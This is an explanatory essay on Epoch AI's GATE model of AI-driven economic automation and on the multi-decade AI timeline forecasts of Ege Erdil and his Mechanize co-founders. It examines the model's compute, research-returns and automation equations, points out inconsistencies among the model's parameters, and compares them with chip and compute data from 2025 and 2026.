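# Epoch AI's economic automation models and the case for multi-decade AI timelines

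## The researchers, the model and the dates in dispute

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most human work, usually called AI timelines, differ by decades. In spring 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years. Economists such as William Nordhaus thought a change on that scale might be more than a century off. Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, cited both opinions and gave an estimate between them of about 20 years until AI can do all the work people now do remotely by computer.

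Erdil was then leaving Epoch AI, a research institute that studies how computing power and better algorithms advance AI and how this may affect the economy. On 21 March 2025, five weeks before the article, Epoch had released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, with Erdil as lead author. The model and the article are hard to reconcile.

### Epoch AI, GATE and Mechanize

GATE is an integrated assessment model, which means it combines a model of a technology with a model of the economy and lets each affect the other. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules. The first turns spending on chips, data centres and research into computing power, the second turns computing power into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output. Part of that output then goes back into AI. A hypothetical "social planner" chooses how much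 to invest at each moment to maximise the value of a typical household's consumption over time. Epoch also put the model on the web as an interactive tool, where users can change the assumptions and see the results.

Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page lists Sevilla as one of nine authors of the model's documentation. Erdil is listed first, and the others include Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett soon left Epoch. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced on 17 April that they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to fully automate the economy. Besiroglu's departure drew the most notice because Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

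Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. In these, a model might have to add a feature to a program or find a bug, and its grade serves as the training signal. The company is starting with software engineering and aims eventually to cover all valuable work. The founders hold that most of the value of AI will come from ordinary labour rather than from brilliant artificial scientists, and that current models fall short because they are unreliable, lose track of long contexts and cannot carry out long plans. Erdil's case for late dates rests partly on the same diagnosis. The company also uses this diagnosis to sell its product, so the founders have a commercial interest in the claim that AI lacks practice at messy, everyday work. Although the founders forecast late dates, Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu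 as wanting a fully automated economy "as fast as possible".

Erdil's article appeared in Epoch's newsletter nine days after the Mechanize announcement, but it was not the institute's position. According to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, the newsletter's posts give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. Erdil wrote that many colleagues at Epoch expected full automation much sooner than he did.

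### Compute, reasoning models and medians

Nearly every argument about these dates depends on computing power, or compute, which researchers measure in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. A developer uses training compute to create a model and pays for it once. Running the finished model takes inference compute, which someone pays for at every use. Training and inference use the same chips, so chips that are training a new model are not available to run existing models.

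Compute grows so fast that researchers describe it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Besiroglu thought perhaps three or four more were possible before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

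Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by a factor for algorithmic progress. If a new training method reaches the old result with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. This measure makes the GATE model tractable, but *GATE* acknowledges that reducing all algorithmic progress to one number misses improvements that help large models more than small ones.

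A reasoning model is trained, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), to work through long chains of steps before it answers. Those steps use inference compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of its economic model, discusses reasoning models because using more compute on each attempt may let an AI model do tasks it otherwise couldn't.

The dates are mostly medians. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. It doesn't show how widely the rest of the probability is spread, so a late median can still leave a real chance of an early arrival. Erdil's probability is spread very widely. The article with the 20-year median also puts the chance of full automation of remote work within 10 years at around 30%. In an Epoch podcast of March 2025, Erdil and Barnett agreed that the chance of transformation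 is highest in the next ten years or so, because compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace for much longer than that. If transformation has not come by then, progress slows and the remaining probability stretches far into the future.

Forecasts also differ in which event they predict. AI may be able to do a job years before firms automate it, and firms may automate many jobs before the effect appears in growth figures. In the podcast, Barnett gave a median of 10 to 15 years, perhaps less, for AI with the abilities needed to drive economic growth of 30% a year. Barnett's median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more, because Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that such abilities would produce it.

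### The forecasts from 2023 to 2026

The first of these forecasts comes from *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023. In it, Habryka asked Erdil, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, in what year AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. The table compares their answers with those from the podcast, the interview and the article of spring 2025. Each calendar year in the table is the forecaster's median, in years, added to the year they gave it.

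| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Nov. 2023 | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 4 years (2027) | Habryka |
| Cotra | Nov. 2023 | The same | 13 years (2036) | Habryka |
| Erdil | Nov. 2023 | The same | 40 years (2063) | Habryka |
| Erdil | March 2025 | AI able to do any job that people could in principle do remotely | About 30 years (2055) | Erdil and Barnett |
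| Erdil | March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% for a few years running | About 35 years (2060) | Erdil and Barnett |
| Barnett | March 2025 | The same | 10 to 15 years (2035–2040) | Erdil and Barnett |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Economic growth above 30% a year | 20 years or slightly more (2045 or later) | Erdil and Barnett |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years (2045) | Erdil |
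| Besiroglu | April 2025 | AI able to do literally everything that people can do remotely | Five years or 20% sooner than Erdil (about 2040) | Patel |

In 2023 the three forecasters' answers to a single question differed tenfold, and the dialogue shows where much of the gap came from. Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much training compute AI would need to match people, then when the world would be able to afford it. They disagreed about the amount. Erdil thought this method had about an even chance of capturing most of what matters. If it did, Erdil said, Cotra's date would be roughly right. If it didn't, nobody had another clear path to human-level AI, and the sensible default was the long wait usual for a technology that seems possible but that no one has a concrete plan to build. Erdil's 40 years therefore came from averaging in doubt about the whole method, rather than from a pessimistic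 estimate of compute.

By March 2025 Erdil's timeline had shortened to about 30 years, mainly because AI revenues were growing faster than Erdil had expected. In 2023 Erdil had expected the leading AI companies to take ten years to reach revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion a year, but in the podcast Erdil thought 2028 or 2029 more likely. Progress in mathematics had also been faster than Erdil had predicted, but this mattered less because mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy.

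Barnett shared Erdil's belief that ordinary labour matters more than genius, but still expected the change in less than half the time. One of his arguments was that AI had mastered complex games in the late 2010s and natural language in the early 2020s, and was now mastering mathematics and reasoning. If only three or four such domains remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil answered that training compute had grown by about nine orders of magnitude over that period and could not keep growing like that, which Barnett granted. Erdil also doubted that the remaining domains could be counted this way, since someone in 2010 could have said that one or two problems were left, and each success since then had exposed a weakness people had overlooked. Barnett was not persuaded that models were only being patched one puzzle at a time, because on GPQA, a test of graduate-level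 science questions, they had gone from little better than guessing to beating the experts in about a year.

Barnett also objected that if every revision moves a forecast in the same direction, the forecaster can predict the next one and should make it now. Erdil replied that there had been too few revisions to show a bias. But the article that followed about a month later put the median at 20 years, not 30, which supports Barnett's objection. The milestones are worded slightly differently, but not enough to explain a ten-year gap, and Erdil gave no reason for the change. Erdil's forecast went from 40 to 30 to 20 years in a year and a half, which suggests that the direction of the revisions deserves more attention than any one number. The forecasts were also loosely labelled. Patel, who disclosed an investment in Mechanize, headed the part of the interview about 2045 with the claim that human-level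 AI would take another three decades, when 2045 was two decades away.

Erdil and Besiroglu have also said what would change their minds. Erdil wanted to see fast, clear improvement in what both call agency, the ability to pursue a goal sensibly as circumstances change. He would have counted skill at unfamiliar video games as stronger evidence than revenue. Besiroglu described a similar test in conversation with Patel, in which a model downloads a newly released game that has no online guides and plays it to the end. He would not have changed his mind much if OpenAI's revenue reached $100 billion a year, but he would have at $500 billion.

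The last forecasts in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett each attached a number to a stated milestone appear to be those of spring 2025, so they don't reflect anything AI has done since. A New York Times report on Mechanize in June 2025 gave the founders' range for the full automation of labour as 10 to 30 years, which roughly matches their combined spring forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a chart of forecasts made between 2023 and April 2026, includes Erdil and Besiroglu but not Barnett. It uses an easier milestone than Erdil's, the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of the forecasters on it moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, though FutureSearch names Besiroglu as an exception. Several then moved to later dates during 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between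 January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. They included Kokotajlo, by then known for the scenario AI 2027, whose median for AI that can take over a company's programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### A fast model and a slow forecast

GATE points to a much faster timeline than 2045. Epoch AI reported that automation in the model raises economic growth to between two and twenty times its recent average of about 3% a year. It also reported that, even under cautious assumptions, the world would have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Those tasks include physical work, which Erdil's milestone excludes. Epoch advised against reading the results as precise predictions but expected the broad dynamics to be real.

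Erdil finds explosive growth quite plausible once AI has automated much of the economy, but expects that automation to take longer than the shorter forecasts predict. Erdil bases the article's 20-year estimate on the growth of AI revenue, the amount of compute that artificial workers will need, the difficulty of real jobs, and doubts that AI can speed up its own development without far more hardware. The article never mentions GATE. It is puzzling that Erdil led the work on GATE, a model in which investment and growth rise so quickly, and a month later expected the automation of remote work alone to take two decades.

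## How GATE turns spending into computing power

Growth in GATE becomes very fast, even though the model mostly errs toward making computing power too hard to get. By default, software research has steep diminishing returns, and buying chips quickly costs far more than it has in practice. The model is more optimistic in what it leaves out, above all data.

### Chips, better chips and better algorithms

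AI spending in GATE goes to chips and the factories and data centres that make and house them, to research into better chips, or to research into better algorithms. *GATE* puts annual spending in 2025, when the simulation starts, at about $200 billion on the first, $100 billion on the second and $5 billion on the third.

The model then tracks three quantities. Q is the physical stock of compute, in FLOP per year. H is hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that a dollar of chips provides. S is software efficiency, a multiplier that starts at 1 and rises as algorithms improve. Effective compute is Q × S. Epoch based the starting value of H on Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for training AI. The H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and cost $30,000 to $40,000, which gives roughly 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar.

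Better algorithms improve every chip, including those already running, whereas better chip designs improve only the chips bought afterwards. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and spends enough to buy another 100. If chips become 27.5% better per dollar before the purchase, the new ones supply 127.5 units, and the total is 227.5 instead of 200, a gain of about 14%. If algorithms improve by 27.5% instead, the gain applies to all 200 units, and the total is equivalent to 255. If the world had bought only 10 new units, better chips would have raised the total by 2.5%, and better algorithms would still have raised it by 27.5%. Hardware research therefore raises the total fastest when the stock of chips is growing quickly.

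The equation for effective compute, C, has one term for each of these effects and one for wear:

change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I × H × S

Here δ is the share of chips lost each year, and I is what the new chips would cost without any surcharge for haste.

### Diminishing returns to research

Hardware and software efficiency both follow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe growth through research:

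growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × spending^λ

The exponent λ determines how much extra research spending speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the research budget would double the rate of progress. The default is 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds progress up by only about 10%. The exponent is low partly because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated an exponent of about 0.4 for human research effort from the history of the chess program Stockfish. More money also doesn't buy proportionally more effort, because it partly raises the price of research, so *GATE* multiplies 0.4 by 0.35. *GATE* uses the Stockfish estimate for chips as well as AI software, though it calls its reliance on that estimate weak.

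The exponent φ measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas. Epoch calculated it from the ratio λ/φ, for which there is better evidence. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found a ratio of around 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and chess. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model of AI automation influenced GATE, used graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022 to estimate a ratio of 5.2 for hardware. Dividing λ = 0.4 by these ratios gives φ = 0.32 for software and about 0.077 for hardware, so software ideas run out much faster.

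The last constant, θ, makes the equation match the growth rates of early 2025, which Epoch AI put at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The software rate means a doubling about every 16 months. Studies of language models and image recognition had found doublings every 8 or 9 months, but Epoch AI chose a slower pace because progress towards automating all tasks is probably slower than progress on narrow tests.

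GATE also gives both kinds of efficiency a ceiling. It multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, counted in orders of magnitude. With a software ceiling of 10^4, a hundredfold improvement covers two of the four available orders of magnitude, so the ceiling alone halves the growth rate. Diminishing returns cut it further. If spending stays constant, growth at that point is

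0.70 × 100^(−0.32) × 0.5 ≈ 0.08

or about 8% a year. At this declining pace, software takes about six years to become 10 times as efficient and more than 20 to become 100 times as efficient.

That result depends heavily on φ, and Epoch's two accounts of the model give different values for it. In the paper, φ comes from the exponent of 0.4, before the adjustment for prices, but the research equation uses the adjusted exponent of 0.14. The ratio λ/φ in the equation is therefore 0.44 instead of the 1.25 that the evidence suggested. Epoch AI's documentation for the online tool lists a ratio of 1.25 and a λ of 0.14, which implies a φ of about 0.11. The table shows how growth slows in each case when spending is constant.

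| Software efficiency (start of 2025 = 1) | Yearly growth if φ = 0.32 | Yearly growth if φ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 25% | 41% |
| 100 | 8% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 8% |

The gap is just as wide if spending can rise. If we ignore the ceiling, a φ of 0.32 requires research spending to grow almost fivefold each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same speed, while a φ of 0.11 requires it to grow by only about 75%. The same ratio is central to the dispute over whether software progress can keep accelerating without more hardware.

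Several other defaults differ within the paper. The software ceiling is 10^4 in its table and 10^5 in the text below. The table also lists λ for software as 0.0625, which is outside its allowed range of 0.14 to 1. The 0.0625 and 0.14 were almost certainly swapped, because the text and the calculation of θ both use 0.14. Starting expenditure on software research is $5 billion in the table and $10 billion in the text, but the estimate is based on 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, which comes to $5 billion. The documentation has 10^4, 0.14 and $5 billion. The calculations above use the first two values, and the third doesn't affect them because θ adjusts to fit. Raising the ceiling to 10^5 would change little at first. After a hundredfold improvement in software, growth would be just under 10% a year instead of 8%.

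### How high the ceilings are

The hardware ceiling is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting level. It is based on an estimate of the least energy today's type of chip could ever use per operation, and it assumes electricity at a tenth of today's price and chips that last ten years. *GATE* warns that something else might stop progress sooner.

The software ceiling is much more speculative. Epoch considered three ways of estimating it. The first, a theoretical argument about the smallest network that could classify a standard set of images, suggested that researchers could have trained a leading image model with 10 orders of magnitude less compute. The second compared a rough estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI with the compute a human brain uses in 30 years, and suggested that 12 orders of magnitude of improvement were possible. The third extended the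 trend in algorithms, which had improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014. Epoch thought it more likely than not that they would improve by another four.

The default follows the trend, which gives by far the lowest of the three figures. If the brain comparison were right, software would still be improving by about 13% a year after a hundredfold gain, even with the higher φ. Epoch's choice is defensible because the two larger figures are evidence only that efficient learning may be possible, not that researchers will learn how to achieve it. But the choice is cautious, and it makes late dates more likely.

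### The price of building quickly

Chip factories take years to build and depend on specialised suppliers, so GATE charges extra when the stock of compute expands fast. The full cost of a year's new chips is

cost = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I × H / Q)^χ − 1]

where I is again the price without frictions, χ sets how steeply costs rise, and a is a timescale in years. The default timescale is 2 years, because factories built between 1990 and 2020 typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. The default exponent, 4, has no such measurement behind it. Epoch assumed quadratic costs for ordinary capital and judged that chips must be considerably harder to scale.

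If the world adds as many chips in a year as it already has, I × H / Q equals 1 and the bracket is 3^4 − 1 = 80. Dividing by χ × a = 8 gives 10, so doubling the stock in a year costs ten times the frictionless price.

| Chips added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost as a multiple of the frictionless price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

These figures exclude depreciation. GATE assumes that 30% of the stock is lost each year, so the second row shows the cost of keeping the stock constant. Doubling the stock in a year requires adding 130%, at about 16 times the frictionless price.

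The real stock has grown faster than that without any such surcharge. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. By year-end companies had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were already operating. That 200% increase should have cost 39 times the frictionless price, or more than four times even with the mildest settings that Epoch considers plausible. But the frictionless price in GATE is the market price of an H100, and compute became cheaper than that. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 chips delivered about 2.3 times as much computing performance per dollar as H100s in late 2025. The H100 had gone on sale about three years earlier, so this is an improvement of roughly 30% a year, close to GATE's default for hardware.

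A second assumption, a small starting stock of compute, partly offsets the surcharge. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP per year for running AI, after cutting estimates of the world total by about a factor of ten to allow for chips that AI developers can't use. Epoch's later figures imply that the physical stock at the start of 2025 was around 20 times larger than GATE's starting value. Because the model's stock is so small, $200 billion would almost double it in a year, even at the inflated cost and after allowing for wear. The real stock tripled, so GATE's starting pace looks somewhat slow, but by much less than the 39-fold surcharge suggests.

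In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with an earlier trend of about 2.3-fold a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips alone. The amount of new computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the first rush to buy chips, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further in the latest figures, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

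In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year, and capacity for running AI agents 4.6-fold. GATE's hardware measure counts only raw operations, so any gain beyond that in chips' capacity to run agents would have to enter the model as better software.

The surcharge may still become realistic. The largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70% in 2025, and total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Josh You, who wrote Epoch's analysis, reported that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026. He also argued that the leading AI companies could soon use up the spare capacity that had let them grow faster than the industry. To keep quadrupling their compute after that, they would need the whole industry's investment to more than double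 every year, which he thought feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. GATE's cost curve therefore looks too steep for the years since 2024, when AI was still a small part of the economy, but it could be about right for the 2030s.

### Wear and heat

The 30% yearly loss of chips comes from a study by George Ostrouchov and colleagues of 18,688 graphics processors in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The processors lasted 2.8 years on average, although replacements installed in 2017 did better. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database doesn't subtract retired chips, on the grounds that many sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use and that newer ones now make up most of the stock. The assumed loss rate matters little while the stock is tripling, but much more if purchases level off.

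Heat ultimately limits usable compute in GATE to 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year, the most that highly efficient chips could perform with 1% of the energy the Earth radiates in a year. The stock at the end of 2025 was more than eight orders of magnitude below that.

### Data, parallel training and new abilities

In GATE, a shortage of data cannot slow AI progress. The documentation counts better data as a form of software progress, but the model has no separate stock of text, recordings or practice tasks that must grow along with compute. *GATE* acknowledges that this could make its automation dates too early, especially for work that requires physical experiments, where data is expensive to collect. If Mechanize's founders, who include GATE's lead author, are right that AI lacks practice at everyday work, the model omits one of the main obstacles to automation.

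GATE also omits limits on the size of a single training run. Some training steps must happen in sequence, and chips lose time passing data to one another, so adding chips eventually stops helping. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that these delays could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. GATE's default training requirement is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Even if software progress reached its ceiling and supplied four of those orders of magnitude, training would still require 10^32.5 physical FLOP, unless extra inference compute made up some of the difference.

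GATE treats all progress in algorithms as a reduction in the compute needed, which could make its automation dates too early or too late. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, greatly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does little to create new ones. A new design might instead let models do work that no earlier model could do, while reducing the compute needed for other work by almost nothing. In GATE both only increase S, so distillation would bring full automation closer than it should, and the new design would hardly bring it closer at all.

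## How GATE turns computing power into automated work

GATE also needs a rule for how much work AI can do with a given amount of effective compute. The rule has three main constants, and Epoch AI had little evidence for any of them. With the default values, AI automates nothing new until the largest training run reaches about 10^28 effective FLOP. Each tenfold increase beyond that lets AI automate another 15% of the world's tasks. The largest training runs of late 2026 were probably close to that threshold.

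### The automation function

In *GATE*, every task in the economy has a position i on a line from 0, the easiest for AI, to 1, the hardest. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on compute, C:

- f = f₀ if C is at or below T / 10^Δ
- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ if C is between T / 10^Δ and T
- f = 1 if C is above T

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. T is the training requirement, the effective compute at which AI can do every task. Δ is the FLOP gap, the number of orders of magnitude between T and the point where new automation begins. f₀ is the share of tasks automated by the start of 2025. Logarithms are base 10.

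Users of the online tool set the gap, Δ, as a fraction of the distance between the starting run and the training requirement. The starting run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Google used to train Gemini Ultra. The default requirement, 10^36.5 FLOP, is 10.8 orders of magnitude higher. With the default fraction of 0.55, Δ is 5.9 orders of magnitude and new automation starts at 10^30.6 FLOP.

Take a training run of 10^31 FLOP with no extra inference. It is 0.44 orders of magnitude past the threshold, so AI can do

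0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 / 5.94 ≈ 0.17

or 17% of tasks. Because the function uses logarithms, going from 10^31 to 10^32 adds as many tasks as going from 10^35 to 10^36, which takes 10,000 times as much compute. If compute grows at a steady percentage rate, the automated share therefore rises in a straight line over time. Epoch chose this shape for simplicity, and the model would work with any other.

The initial 10% mostly reflects automation that came before modern AI. Epoch reasoned that the world was spending about 0.1% of its output on computing by the 2000s, which in GATE's equations corresponds to automating 10% of tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had also found that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Epoch doesn't specify which real jobs come early or late on the line of tasks, and physical work has no separate line.

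### Where the training requirement comes from

The figure of 10^36.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much compute it would take to train AI that could transform the economy. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra based the estimate on comparisons with biology. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, who later re-examined one part of the report, the report combines six of these comparisons and assumes the designs and algorithms of 2020.

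One comparison starts from the computation in a human brain over the first 30 years of life, about 10^24 FLOP. Another is based on the total computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. Others start from the size of the human brain and vary the length of the plans the AI must learn to carry out, from seconds to years. Cotra weighted the results by plausibility and got a very wide distribution. Epoch took 10^36.5 as a rough central value and lets users choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41.

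Cotra's general approach has held up well. The February 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that AI kept improving mainly because companies used more compute, as Cotra had assumed. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Overall, Cotra and Tom Davidson expected the effective compute available for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

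But this record concerns how fast compute has grown, so it provides little evidence about how much is required. An accurate growth rate would be compatible with a requirement of 10^33 or 10^41. According to the essay, the most plausible comparison, a brain-sized model that plans over hours or days, gives a result near Cotra's average, so dropping all the others would barely change the forecast. That makes the estimate less arbitrary, but it still depends on the idea that a model needs about as much computing capacity as a brain.

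The best evidence for that idea is an estimate Hans Moravec made in 1976. He calculated that the part of the human brain that handles vision had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer systems then used for vision. At the usual pace of improvement in chips, computers would catch up around 2016, which is roughly when computer vision became good. *GATE* cites this as a remarkably accurate prediction. But it is only one success, and it concerns an ability with its own region of the brain. Nothing comparable exists for running a project or negotiating a contract.

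Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such estimates, objected that some new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant, much as the aeroplane changed what was possible in flight. The closest thing to such a change so far is the reasoning model, which arrived in 2024. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that it did change the trend, but probably by too little to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

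The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, but sets its own requirement by extrapolating a benchmark measure called the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. This uses data on what AI can actually do, but still requires a guess about how long a time horizon AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers.

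GATE's default also seems to mix two units. Cotra's estimate counts FLOP used with 2020 algorithms, but GATE uses it unchanged while setting software efficiency to 1 in 2025. Five years of algorithmic progress at GATE's rate of 70% a year would cut the requirement 14-fold, to about 10^35.3 FLOP. At the 200% a year in the February 2026 essay, it would fall about 240-fold, to 10^34.1. Either correction would make automation come earlier, though both are small compared with a range of eight orders of magnitude.

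### The evidence for the FLOP gap

The FLOP gap matters as much as the training requirement because it determines whether automation spreads gradually or nearly all at once. Davidson (2023) introduced the idea in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defining the gap as the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. "Readily" meant that firms could profitably make the necessary changes to their work within a year.

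Davidson's best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Language models also seemed likely to solve some tests with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and real work is more varied than tests.

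The gap looks much smaller when estimated from human brains. Davidson cited data in which a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, and "heroically" extrapolated this to 120 points for a brain ten times as large. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. But AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so quite limited systems could automate part of the economy early, which would widen the gap.

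Automating part of a job is often awkward, because someone has to reorganise the rest, so AI that can usefully do 20% of tasks may already be close to AI that can do them all. But long tasks may need a different kind of training. If a model can learn the easy tasks from ten-second exercises but needs month-long exercises for the hard ones, that difference alone widens the gap by about five orders of magnitude of training compute.

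Epoch borrowed the concept but chose its own number. It assumed that compute would grow by five orders of magnitude in a decade, and some studies had suggested that AI could automate substantial work within that time. Epoch therefore put the start of new automation near 10^30.5, which gives the fraction of 0.55. To go from 20% of tasks to all of them, GATE requires 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's 4. GATE also counts physical tasks, which may justify a wider gap, but Epoch doesn't make that argument and calls its evidence weak.

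### What reasoning models add

GATE represents the benefit of longer reasoning with a single multiplier:

adjusted compute = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the compute of the largest training run, and ι is the factor by which a developer increases inference compute. In the exponent, m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. By default, ι can be as high as 10^5 and m is 2, so extra inference compute can have the same effect as making the training run up to 10^2.5, or about 300, times as large.

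The 10^31 run therefore counts as 10^33.5, almost exactly halfway across the gap. AI can now do 55% of tasks instead of 17%.

The limit of 10^5 combines two effects. Four of the five orders of magnitude come from using more inference compute on each task. A 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch, published before the first reasoning models, found that this could work over two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task. The fifth comes from reversing overtraining, the practice of training a small model on more data than is most efficient so that it takes less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb that each technique could save about one order of magnitude, so GATE's limit assumes that several techniques work together.

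The full multiplier is available from the first day of the simulation and never changes. Including reasoning models extends AI's reach as much as lowering the training requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^34 would. New automation also starts with a training run of 10^28.1 instead of 10^30.6.

This causes a problem with the FLOP gap. Epoch chose the threshold by projecting training compute five orders of magnitude ahead. But the function applies the threshold after the inference multiplier, so automation begins after training compute grows by only 2.4 orders of magnitude. At the pace Epoch assumed, that takes about five years instead of the ten implied by the argument behind the default settings.

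The table shows how much the constants matter. Each row after the first changes one constant from its default to the minimum or maximum that Epoch allows.

| Setting | Adjusted compute at which new automation starts | Training run that gets there with maximum inference | Tasks within reach of a 10^31 run with maximum inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 55% |
| Training requirement of 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 10^26.5 | 100% |
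| Training requirement of 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 10^30.1 | 20% |
| Gap fraction of 0.4 | 10^32.2 | 10^29.7 | 38% |
| Gap fraction of 0.8 | 10^27.9 | 10^25.4 | 69% |

In the last row, the model's starting run of 5 × 10^25 is already past the threshold, although Epoch meant that setting to describe a world in which AI still needed two more orders of magnitude of compute before automating more work.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE's median settings give human-level AI in 2034. If human-level AI means AI that can do every task, the largest training run has to grow from 5 × 10^25 to 10^34 effective FLOP in about nine years, which is almost an order of magnitude a year.

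### What a digital worker costs to run

Being able to do a task is not enough, because someone also has to pay for the inference compute. GATE counts AI labour in digital workers. The number of them on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by R, the amount that replaces one human worker for a year:

R = max(1, C_i / C_T)^m × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁ × i)

C_i is the training compute at which AI can do task i without extra inference. The second factor is the minimum compute needed to run AI on the task. By default, γ₀ is 15 and γ₁ is 9, so this minimum rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest.

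Epoch based the lower figure on reading printed characters, one of the first tasks that computers took over. An early neural network needed up to about a million operations per character. At 20 characters a second, that is 6 × 10^14 operations a year, which an H100 could perform in less than a second. For the hardest task, Epoch started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. It raised this to 10^24 a year because brains are very efficient. One digital worker on that task would need about 32 H100s running continuously.

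The first factor is the surcharge for tasks that AI can do only by reasoning for longer. It is 1 if the training run is large enough for the task. Otherwise, with m = 2, every order of magnitude missing from training costs two orders of magnitude in inference. For the 10^31 run, the surcharge makes costs climb extremely fast:

| Position of the task on the line | Surcharge | FLOP per year for one digital worker | In H100s |
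|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | None | 3 × 10^16 | One chip runs 1 million workers |
| 30% | 57 times | 3 × 10^19 | One chip runs 1,100 workers |
| 40% | 1,200 times | 5 × 10^21 | One chip runs 7 workers |
| 55% | 100,000 times | 8 × 10^24 | One worker needs 260 chips |

These are effective FLOP, so if software became ten times as efficient, the worker in the last row would need 26 chips. Even so, 10^31 effective FLOP a year would run only about 1.2 million AI workers on the hardest task. If the world's 3.6 billion human workers were spread evenly over the line, each 1% of the line would employ 36 million. The 55% therefore describes what AI could do if cost didn't matter, and GATE's planner would leave the last few per cent to people.

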